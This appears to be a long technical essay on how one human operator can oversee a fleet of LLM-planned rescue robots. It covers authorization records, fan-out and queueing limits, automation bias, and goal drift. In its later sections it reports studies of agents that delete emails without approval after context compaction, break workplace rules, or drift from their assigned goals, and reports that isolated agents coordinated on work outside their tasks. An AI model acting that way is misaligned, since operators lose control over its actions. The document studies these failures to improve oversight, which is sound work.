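The last assumption is especially hard to meet with a large fleet. At 4.4 percent of decisions, 600 commands would produce about 27 requests. An operator who answers each one correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 76 percent chance (0.99^27) of getting all 27 right. The number of requests may be higher still, because longer missions give the model more chances to give a correct action a low score, which lowers the threshold and puts more actions on the lists.

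The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of practice missions, so an unlucky set can leave a particular fleet below its target.

Conformal prediction does not account for the stakes of an action. A robot will ask which of two equally empty bays to use if their scores are close, but it will force a door without asking if that is the only action above the threshold. It will also act without asking if the model confidently takes "everyone" to include robots. The review rule should therefore determine whether forcing a door needs authorization, however confident the model is. The robots' uncertainty can add to the requests the rule requires but never remove any.

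### One operator and 40 robots

Chen and colleagues took some decisions away from both the person and the language model. They simulated search and rescue in a chemical plant a kilometre across, with one operator and 40 robots in five groups. Experts wrote the mission's rules in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. Some rules require that a specific response eventually follow whenever a robot observes a specific event. Others set priorities, such as rescuing people before fighting fires.

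Software turns the rules into an automaton, a diagram of the states a mission can be in and the tasks that lead from one to the next. The planning software uses the automaton to choose a permitted order of tasks, so the operator never has to check that rescue comes before firefighting. During the mission, the automaton also shows whether the robots can still satisfy the rules. A language model works out the steps within each task, often suggesting more than one way to do it, and an optimization program assigns the steps to robots.

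The operator handles decisions that the rules can't settle. Events such as a new fire or a missing extinguisher trigger requests to the operator, who can correct what the robots have misidentified, choose or change a plan, move tasks between robots, or mark an area to search. In one case, the system mislabeled disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and the rescue of a critically injured person would have failed if an expert hadn't corrected the error. In another, it treated green smoke as useful for the mission when it was a toxic gas fire.

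In an 11-minute mission, the system handled 41 tasks made up of 155 steps and kept all of them in a permitted order. In a separate comparison, it completed 96 percent of its tasks, while the next-best planner completed 76 percent.

The operator made 140 inputs during the 11-minute mission, or one every 4.7 seconds, and most of them concerned what the robots had seen. The operator was therefore busy, even though the paper's abstract also reports 77 percent fewer interventions. The next section covers how long a person could sustain that pace.

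The 77 percent comes from a different test, in which 18 volunteers used the system and also planned by hand. The average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, but the paper doesn't give the unit. This drop is unlikely to describe the 11-minute mission, which had 140 inputs for 41 tasks, or 3.4 per task. The abstract also claims a 49 percent drop in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from a questionnaire about workload. Stress measured with sensors fell by 11.2 percent.

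Fewer interventions aren't necessarily better. The three volunteers with relevant expertise intervened more often than the others (1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3), and their plans scored 9.8 for quality, compared with 9.0. The experts may have been better planners, but the researchers also tested the system without human verification. The quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Given that difference, verification seems worth 13 seconds per plan.

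The trials on real robots were much smaller. Three operators shared eight robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres, and each operator intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. The system completed every task. These results support the approach, but they don't show that one person can run 40 physical robots. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their planning assumes the robots can carry out each action reliably, although current machines can't do some of them.

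### What an authorization should contain

If the operator clicks "yes" on a request to force a door, the software needs to know exactly what the yes covers. In the invented plant, the record could look like this:

```
{"plan_version": 4,
 "action": "force_door",
 "robot": "tracked_1",
 "place": "door_N3",
 "valid_only_if": ["gas_below_limit", "no_person_within_5_m"],
 "uses": 1,
 "start_within_seconds": 120,
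 "if_no_answer": "back_away_and_wait"}
```

The plan version matters because the operator judged the door as part of a particular plan. If the planner then writes version 5, in which two walkers are waiting on the other side of door N3, it has to request authorization again. A new version that changes nothing near the door could keep the old authorization, but only if ordinary code, rather than the planner, checks that nothing there has changed.

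The authorization depends on conditions in the plant, which can change after the operator approves a step. The gas reading may be safe at the time of approval but unsafe a minute later, when the robot reaches the door. The dispatch gate should therefore check the conditions again just before the robot acts, and the operator's approval should never override a failed check.

An authorization should cover only what the person was asked to approve, which here is one robot, one door and one attempt. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same principle to chains of agents, where no agent should pass on more authority than it received. If the tracked machine's agent asks a walker to help, the walker doesn't gain permission to force the door.

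An expiry time on an authorization limits how old the operator's information can be. The right length depends on how fast the situation changes, so two minutes might suit a door near a solvent leak and an hour might suit a locked office upstairs. The limit should apply to starting the action. Otherwise the authorization could expire while the arm is halfway through the door and leave the robot stuck there, which is worse than finishing or never starting.

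*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that failed login requests often occurred alongside code that mishandled expired credentials. Those were software logins, but an expiring robot authorization needs the same kind of code, so the builders should test what a robot does when its authorization expires on the way to the door, and when its clock disagrees with the operator's.

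The last line of the record covers what happens when the operator doesn't answer. Silence should never count as approval, because the operator may be busy or the connection may be down. Chen and colleagues assumed a perfect connection and named this as a limitation, since disasters often damage communications. Each robot therefore needs to store its default response before it asks for authorization.

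Stopping to wait for authorization isn't always safe. A drone that hovers while it waits will drain its battery, and a walker that stops in a doorway may trap the robots behind it. If a robot is already carrying a survivor out when its next request goes unanswered, it should probably keep going. The operator can avoid this interruption by authorizing the lift and the whole trip to safety together in advance.

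### What the law requires

Sometimes the law requires a review, however burdensome it is. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such duties as a fixed limit on their formula, so every action they cover must be reviewed, whatever the calculation recommends. But the main European and American rules that could apply to robot fleets mostly require that a person be able to oversee and stop a machine, and they seldom specify which of its actions need approval.

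Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. Apart from a special rule for identifying people by biometric data, the article doesn't require a person to approve individual actions.

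Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A fleet owner should check whether the fleet counts as high-risk and which dates are now in force.

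The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires robots that move around by themselves to have, where relevant, a supervisory function. This function must send information to a person at a distance and let that person stop the robot, restart it or move it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. That could conflict with a default that keeps robots searching after they lose contact with the operator, so the designers would need legal advice before choosing that default.

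US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a rescue fleet. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a commander who authorizes a mission once and then supervises it could comply.

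## Working out how many robots one person can oversee

Checkpoints, exceptions and calls for help all go to the same operator, who can look at only one at a time. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. Published figures range from about one robot to 174, largely because the people in these studies were doing different jobs.

### The fan-out formula

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to instruct a robot or sort out its problem. Neglect time is how long the robot can then work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Each cycle lasts for the two times added together, and the operator is busy only during the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the busy share the robot's attention demand:

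attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If each robot takes up that share of one person's time, the number of robots the person can handle is 1 divided by it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a walker in the invented plant can search for 4 minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. It takes up 30 of the operator's every 270 seconds, or one-ninth, so the fan-out is 9. The operator can help eight other walkers during the 4 minutes and get back to the first just as it needs help again.

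Real operators will manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes the formula as an upper bound for identical vehicles that work independently. Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide this time into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If they add 15 seconds to each interaction in the plant, the fan-out drops from 9 to about 6.

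Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed them until they got stuck. The times were too long because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot.

In a planner's fleet, a walker with a misread brief may search the wrong bays for an hour without appearing to need help, so its neglect time looks excellent. An overseer should measure the time until the work goes wrong, even if the robot hasn't detected a problem.

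### From three robots to more than a hundred

In their main experiments, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average.

| Robot | Cluttered maze | Less cluttered maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
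| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

When they made the simplest robots faster, the figure fell to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

The claim that performance falls beyond about three robots is therefore plausible for machines like the bouncing ones, but it isn't a general rule. Even with those, a fourth robot might stand idle. Total performance would fall only if the fourth robot took attention away from the others.

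The best evidence for a limit near eight robots comes from simulated urban search and rescue. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) found that performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had reported the same pattern, but it came from the same group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

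*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found that navigation was the limiting factor for people in this kind of task, and recommended automating it. A language-model planner with tested navigation skills does much of the navigation, so its operator may be able to handle more than eight robots.

Group commands let one person oversee many more robots. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) that the effort of commanding robots independently grows in proportion to their number. It can grow faster if the robots must coordinate closely, as when two push the same box. A command such as "search this building" takes about as long to give for 20 robots as for five, if software chooses the robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface in which the user draws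 where the swarm should spread out.

In an extreme case, one command moves every robot in the same direction. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game that worked this way, in which players used up to 500 simulated robots to push an object through a maze. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) later reported on more than 20,000 such experiments and found that adding robots beyond 50 made little difference. Players did better when the screen showed the group's average position instead of every robot. But they never had to make decisions about individual robots, so these results are little help in estimating how many robots one person could oversee in a search for survivors.

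### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The closest real test came from OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied its final exercise, held in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground vehicles around a military training town. The commander launched plans written in advance and chose tactics such as surveying a building, while software usually picked the vehicles. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it.

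Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software turned these into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1 percent) indicated overload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can do the job.

That average covers very different shifts, and the size of the swarm doesn't explain the differences well.

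| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' day, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 16.2% |
| Visitors' day, remainder | 91 real, 30 virtual | 4.7% |
| Rainy afternoon indoors | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| Exercise alongside a second team | 27 real | 2.3% |
| Two commanders, one measured | 140 real, 50 virtual | 0% |

On visitors' day, the commander launched everything at once and cleared blocked vehicles by hand instead of waiting for them to free themselves. The longest overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came on another day, when the radio network was failing and only 30 virtual vehicles were loaded. Both commanders said picking specific vehicles added to their workload, and one called it "tedious" and "error prone". Workload seems to have depended more on how often the commander had to deal with vehicles individually than on how many there were.

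The conditions were also favourable. Both commanders had helped build the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people watched for safety and changed batteries. Printed tags marked the people and hazards, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a casualty. The headset couldn't track the commanders' eyes, so the visual part of the workload estimate came from a model, and stress probably raised some of the other estimates. In the second OFFSET team, described by Taranta and colleagues, one user controlled 174 vehicles, which supports the idea that group commands work at this scale.

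A fleet can also change size during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. Changing the number by two between clips barely affected accuracy, but people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change. Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more drones and improved slightly after decreases of that size.

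Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit on how many robots one person can oversee impractical, because the number depends on the task and the interface. Their own task involved only watching drones, and software could easily report a missing one. Still, if ten more robots arrive at the plant, it seems sensible to bring them in a few at a time.

### Why average waits mislead

The operator in the invented plant can give one order to the whole fleet, but each robot sends its own requests. Suppose each robot sends a request every 10 minutes on average and the operator needs 20 seconds to review it. Each robot takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time in every 600, so the fan-out formula gives 30 robots.

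That leaves no slack for robots that ask at the same moment. A simple queueing model includes it. If λ (lambda) is the number of requests that arrive per minute and μ (mu) is the number the operator can review per minute, the average time from request to answer in minutes is

1 ÷ (μ − λ)

With 20-second reviews, μ is 3.

| Robots | Requests per minute | Operator busy | Average time to answer | One answer in 20 takes longer than |
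|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 1 min 30 s |
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 28 | 2.8 | 93% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Adding eight robots to the original 20 makes the average wait five times as long. If the operator wants to answer 95 percent of requests within two minutes, the limit is 15 robots, half the number the fan-out formula allows.

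In this model, requests arrive at random, independently and at a steady average rate. Review times average 20 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. One operator answers requests in order of arrival, without breaks. The results are long-run averages, so a two-hour mission with 28 robots that starts with no backlog would probably have shorter waits. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the averages would be 40 seconds for 20 robots and 2 minutes 40 seconds for 28.

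The most dangerous of these assumptions is that requests arrive independently. Suppose a second explosion fills the hall with dust, and all 20 robots send requests to continue at the same time. If the overseer takes exactly 20 seconds to answer each one, the last robot waits 6 minutes 40 seconds. A two-hour mission has about 240 ordinary requests, so the burst would raise the average wait only from 60 to about 72 seconds. An overseer who tracked only the average could easily miss the minutes when most of the fleet was standing still.

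The operator in the study by Chen and colleagues made an input every 4.7 seconds for 11 minutes, which left no time for 20-second reviews. The OFFSET results don't show that anyone could keep up that pace for two hours.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped at junctions and others in the middle of them, forcing drivers to swerve.

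Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

Waymo introduced the confirmation rules early on as a precaution, and they worked in smaller outages. By December, the fleet had grown too large for them. The company doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so the case can't be used to check the queueing figures. The case does confirm that one event can make many vehicles request confirmation at once, and that the delay can hurt people who have nothing to do with the fleet.

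During the outage, Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending the fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lead to fewer questions, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a human check. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

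### When approval becomes a habit

A short queue doesn't prove that the operator is checking anything. If the operator with 28 robots halves the time spent on each request, from 20 seconds to 10, the average wait falls from 5 minutes to 19 seconds.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there are signs that it's wrong. Habituation makes this worse, because people pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) concludes from earlier research that people are less likely to notice a failure when the automation has been consistently reliable, and that heavy workload and tiredness can add to the problem. A reliable planner could therefore make its operator worse at catching its rare mistakes.

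Recent detection rates come mainly from software. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, people fixed 39 percent of the hidden faults. But there were only about two hidden faults per person, so the study doesn't show how carefully someone reads the 200th request from a robot.

The approval rate won't reveal the problem either. If 3 percent of requests are wrong, a two-hour mission with 240 requests contains about seven wrong ones, and an operator who approves everything without reading it will be right 97 percent of the time.

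The operator can also lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening across the site and what is likely to happen next. One OFFSET commander said choosing individual vehicles left no attention for "higher level tasks". In the plant, an operator could answer 20 sensible questions about doors without noticing that no robot is searching bays 9 to 12. Too little work can also harm awareness, according to Hussein and colleagues, so an operator who gets no questions from the robots may be slow to understand a crisis.

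*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that organizations can turn oversight rules into prompts on a dashboard, leaving the operator formally responsible but with little practical chance to object or interrupt. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it fits the operator with 28 robots and 10 seconds per request well.

### Ways to relieve the operator

The same queueing model can compare remedies for the invented operator with 28 robots. The last column assumes that one event makes all 28 robots request review at once and that each review takes exactly 20 seconds, except in the batching row.

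| Change | Average time to answer | Last answer after a burst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min | 9 min 20 s |
| Half as many ordinary questions | 38 s | 9 min 20 s |
| Urgent requests first (one in ten) | 41 s if urgent, 5 min 29 s if not | 9 min 20 s |
| Second operator, half the fleet each | 38 s | 4 min 40 s |
| Second operator, shared queue | 26 s | 4 min 40 s |
| One careful answer to questions with the same cause | 5 min | 1 min |

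On an ordinary day, asking the overseer fewer questions helps about as much as hiring a second person. Designers can start by removing questions that software could answer, such as whether another robot has already searched a bay. They shouldn't remove a question just because the answer has always been yes, since the review rule may still justify asking it if a rare mistake could kill someone.

Batching is the only change in the table that deals well with a burst of requests. If dust is blocking every robot's camera, the operator can spend a full minute on one question and apply the answer to the whole fleet. But batching also adds a risk of common-cause failure, because a wrong answer now reaches all 28 robots. The requests may also look more alike than they are. If 27 robots have dust on their lenses and one has solvent, the screen should show that robot's request separately.

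Prioritizing requests changes which robots wait, but it doesn't reduce the overseer's work. A walker blocking the only exit should go ahead of a drone waiting to check an empty office. Deterministic code should set the order using fixed rules about consequences, because a planner that ranks its own requests can put the one that would expose its misreading last.

The case for more operators is less clear than the table suggests. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of people controlled 24 simulated robots. Pairs who split the robots, 12 each, searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. Sharing does better in the queueing model, but the model leaves out the time an operator needs to learn what an unfamiliar robot has been doing.

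When the two OFFSET commanders divided the training town between them, one felt that their workload was lighter and the other felt that it was heavier, partly because of the extra talking. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with simulations and found some evidence that operators are more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Spare time may therefore be worth giving operators even on days without a burst.

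Planted test errors check the operator's attention rather than delay. The software occasionally inserts a request that the operator should reject, and the dispatch gate blocks it even if the operator approves it. This measures what share of bad requests the operator catches, which the approval rate can't do. A precise estimate requires many test errors. If an operator catches 13 out of 20, the measured rate is 65 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

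The tests also take up places in the queue. Adding one test for every 20 real requests would lengthen the average wait from 60 to 67 seconds with 20 robots, but from 5 minutes to nearly 17 with 28 robots. The tests therefore belong in drills and quiet periods. If a fleet has no quiet periods, it probably has too many robots for its operator.

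## Keeping a long mission on its original goal

A plan that matched the operator's intent at the start of a mission may stop matching it later, even if the operator has answered every request from the fleet, so checking it once before dispatch isn't enough.

### Drift, misreading, forgetting and changes of plan

Goal drift is only one reason a fleet might stop doing what the operator originally asked. All four of these cases could happen in the invented plant.

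| Departure | Case in the invented plant | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first reading | The planner takes "everyone" to include robots and never searches bays 9 to 12 | The first plan already left out those bays |
| Legitimate change of plan | The roof above bay 3 starts to sag, and the operator orders the walkers out | The operator's order came before the change |
| Simple forgetting | The operator said early on that no robot may force a door without asking, and the planner later sends one to force a door | The instruction is missing from the text that the planner now reads |
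| Goal drift | After each report of movement near the leak, the planner moves two more walkers there from the search | The goal is still in the text, and no single change looks large |

These problems need different remedies. Restoring a missing instruction fixes forgetting but may do nothing about drift, because a planner can state its goal correctly and still not pursue it. Comparing each plan with the first one would reveal the drift but not the misreading, because the first plan already contained it. The comparison would also raise a false alarm about bay 3 unless the software had recorded the operator's order.

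Researchers don't all define these categories the same way. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) counts the loss of the goal from the text a model reads as drift, while the table treats it as forgetting. The paper also counts cases where the goal is still in the text but is no longer matched to the thing it refers to. If a second pipe starts leaking, for example, the planner may still have the goal of keeping everyone "away from the leak" but apply it to the wrong pipe.

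### What a summary leaves out

A language model's only memory of the mission is its context, the text that the software gives it to read at each call. The context grows with every report and command. Before it reaches the model's limit, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* how compaction can remove an instruction. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so having a rule in the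 context doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

In a larger set of tests, the summarizing methods kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After the history was compacted, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of episodes. In a sample of 81 compacted episodes, they broke 40 percent of the rules missing from the summary and none of the rules it kept.

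Summaries of real sessions seem to lose fewer instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions between users and agents and found that summaries kept about 81 percent of 269 constraints. Wang and colleagues usually gave each instruction once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may partly explain why they found larger losses. But the summaries of real sessions dropped 37 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6 percent of the requirements for what to build. An agent can work out from its files what it was building, but not what the user told it to leave alone.

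The planner in the invented plant would be in the same position. If a summary omits the search of bay 5, the planner can still see it on the map, but the map doesn't show the operator's instruction to ask before forcing a door.

A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent, points out that a summary is a new text and can make an open question look settled. For example, "Bay 4 looked empty, but the camera was dusty" might become "bay 4 is clear". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents' long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the memory kept a claim but lost the source's limits on how to use that claim.

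A model whose context window can hold the whole mission could do without summaries, but it could still go off course. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that broke down, and those runs rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear link to how full the context was.

### Old observations and old briefs

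A long history also contains outdated information. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent read that a shop gave free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent didn't see the change. When asked about an order of 60, it answered that the order didn't qualify. Similarly, a planner that read "stairwell clear" at ten o'clock might send survivors through the stairwell at eleven, after it had filled with smoke.

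An outdated goal can remain in briefs after the planner has dropped it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes a planner that writes a plan to ship an order. The customer cancels, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent then looks up the latest plan and the latest requirement, and ships the order anyway. Checking the dates wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because both entries are the newest of their kind. Recording which version of the requirement each plan was based on would reveal it.

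The executor's own language model may not notice that a conclusion it was given is out of date. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models a task, all the evidence they needed to solve it, and a conclusion that a parent agent had since replaced. With only the old conclusion, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose it 90 and 94 percent of the time, respectively. When they also had the current conclusion, they chose the old one at most 3 percent of the time, even when the old one appeared 32 times.

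Larger models may do better, but a robot often has only enough computing power for a small one. If a walker's brief is to guard the north door and the planner drops that door from its plan, the software also has to send the walker a message that replaces the brief.

### When a temporary task becomes the goal

A planner often has to pursue a subgoal before the real task is possible. For example, robots may need to clear rubble to reach a bay. If the planner keeps them clearing rubble after the way is open, it is pursuing the subgoal for its own sake.

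Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this directly with an agent that managed a simulated investment fund. Its goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make money for a set number of trading quarters. The researchers then compared its investments with those of an agent that had pursued the emissions goal from the start:

drift through action = share invested in line with the goal in the comparison run − the same share in the test run

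If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. An overseer can use the same measure for a fleet. Suppose the authorized plan for the invented plant has 14 of the 20 robots searching and six guarding the leak. If the planner then moves ten of the searching walkers to the leak, the share of robots searching falls from 70 to 20 percent, a drift of 0.5.

The models tended to drift more the longer the money-making phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than by making wrong purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases in one version of the test but kept old stocks that it should have sold. A planner with this weakness might give every new command correctly but leave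 robots it had assigned earlier guarding a place that no longer matters.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's past responses with random text, drift rose with the number of responses. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their history, but most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

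Newer models resist drift better than older ones when they start with a clean history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had eight models or variants invest in stocks through 30 quarters of news and messages that favoured a different goal, and only the old GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. They then had the other models take over from GPT-4o mini with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. In the hardest version, with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the real goal within ten quarters. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

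The models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task helped. Commanding a fleet is more complicated than ordering patients, but it also differs from the investment test, where every choice served one of two opposed goals, because searching and guarding in the plant are both part of the request. The tested models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in those.

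Inherited drift matters most when one planner replaces another. Suppose the old planner has been moving walkers out of the search. If a stronger model takes over after an hour and reads the old planner's full log, it may keep moving them out. The new model should instead start from the authorized goal and the current map.

Agents can also stray from their tasks together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated on work outside their assigned tasks. The agents were separate runs, though, rather than subagents of one planner.

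### Interrupted missions in MAGMA-Bench

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners can keep track of a robot mission while it changes. It has 1,254 simulated episodes in 12 settings, such as sorting a warehouse or making deliveries, with one to three robots. Each mission requires 10 to 90 successful skills. Some episodes run undisturbed. In others, the user changes the instructions or interrupts a task and wants it finished later, a grasp fails, or the robots miss an object. Some combine several of these problems.

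The planner calls named skills and receives structured reports, so the test leaves out most of the difficulty of seeing and moving. The table gives success rates on undisturbed missions, then results from an audit of the multi-robot logs.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B, trained for these tasks | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one robot | 73.5% | 67.6% | 11.8% |
| Success with two or three robots | 74.3% | 11.4% | 0% |
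| Assignments that didn't fit the current state | 0.09% | 2.04% | 2.90% |
| Wrong reassignments or cancellations at an interruption | 0% | 81.5% | 30.9% |
| Interrupted work successfully resumed | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well with several robots as with one. The small Qwen model nearly matched it with one robot but failed almost every multi-robot mission, so success with one robot is poor evidence that a planner can run a team. The 34 single-robot and 35 multi-robot missions were different tasks, so GPT-6.1 Sol's similar scores don't prove that extra robots didn't hurt its performance.

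The model's clearest weakness in the audit was resuming interrupted work. It succeeded in 12 of 21 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 76 percent. At the measured rate, if five searches were interrupted in the invented plant, about two would be left unfinished on average. No robot would report an error, because none would still have those searches as a task.

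Longer missions were also harder for some models. On the full benchmark, the trained Qwen model's success fell from 72.7 percent on missions of 10 to 15 skills to 21.9 percent on those of 66 to 90. In a smaller set of 215 episodes, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 also did worse as missions got longer, while GPT-6.1 Sol's results went up and down. Gemini kept more of its successes when skills failed than when the user interrupted it. A planner that recovers well from a dropped object may therefore still lose track of a search that the user interrupted.

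A planner with three robots has at most three commands running at once, while the planner in the plant could have 20, any of which might be interrupted. MAGMA-Bench can be used to rule out planners that are unfit for a fleet, but a good score doesn't show that a planner could manage one.

Bernat and colleagues also varied what the planner could remember. With the full history, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 5.7 percent of undisturbed missions, compared with 3.0 percent with only the last 32 messages and 1.0 percent with only the last eight. Results were also worse than with the full history when a second copy of the model kept a description of the mission, partly because the copy that chose the actions had no access to anything the description left out. The model did better than with the full history when the benchmark supplied an accurate list of finished and unfinished goals.

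### Rebuilding the planner's picture at every call

Ordinary software, instead of a model's summary, could provide an accurate description of the mission. The planner in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) works this way. Each prompt starts with the same mission description, priorities and rules, followed by an up-to-date account of the robots, recent failures, pending tasks and the contents of the team's shared map. The prompt doesn't include the history of earlier calls, so it doesn't grow as they accumulate.

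The planner can also assign part of the fleet to a standing protocol. In the experiments, it chose which drones should patrol, and a separate algorithm kept sending them to new regions without further commands, so the search could continue while the planner worked on other tasks.

The third feature is observation age. The prompt shows how long ago the robots last saw each region and which regions have gone unseen the longest. The software calls the planner again when a task fails, when the robots finish their tasks, or when something relevant changes on the map.

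Mendoza and colleagues tested the system in a simulated city 2.5 kilometres across, during a fire that spread over almost 14 hours. Groups of one to four people appeared, moved around and needed an escort to safety. Over five runs, the system rescued 98 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for SPINE-HT, the best earlier design tested. It also used about a sixth as many tokens.

| Version | People rescued |
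|---|---|
| Complete system | 98.1% |
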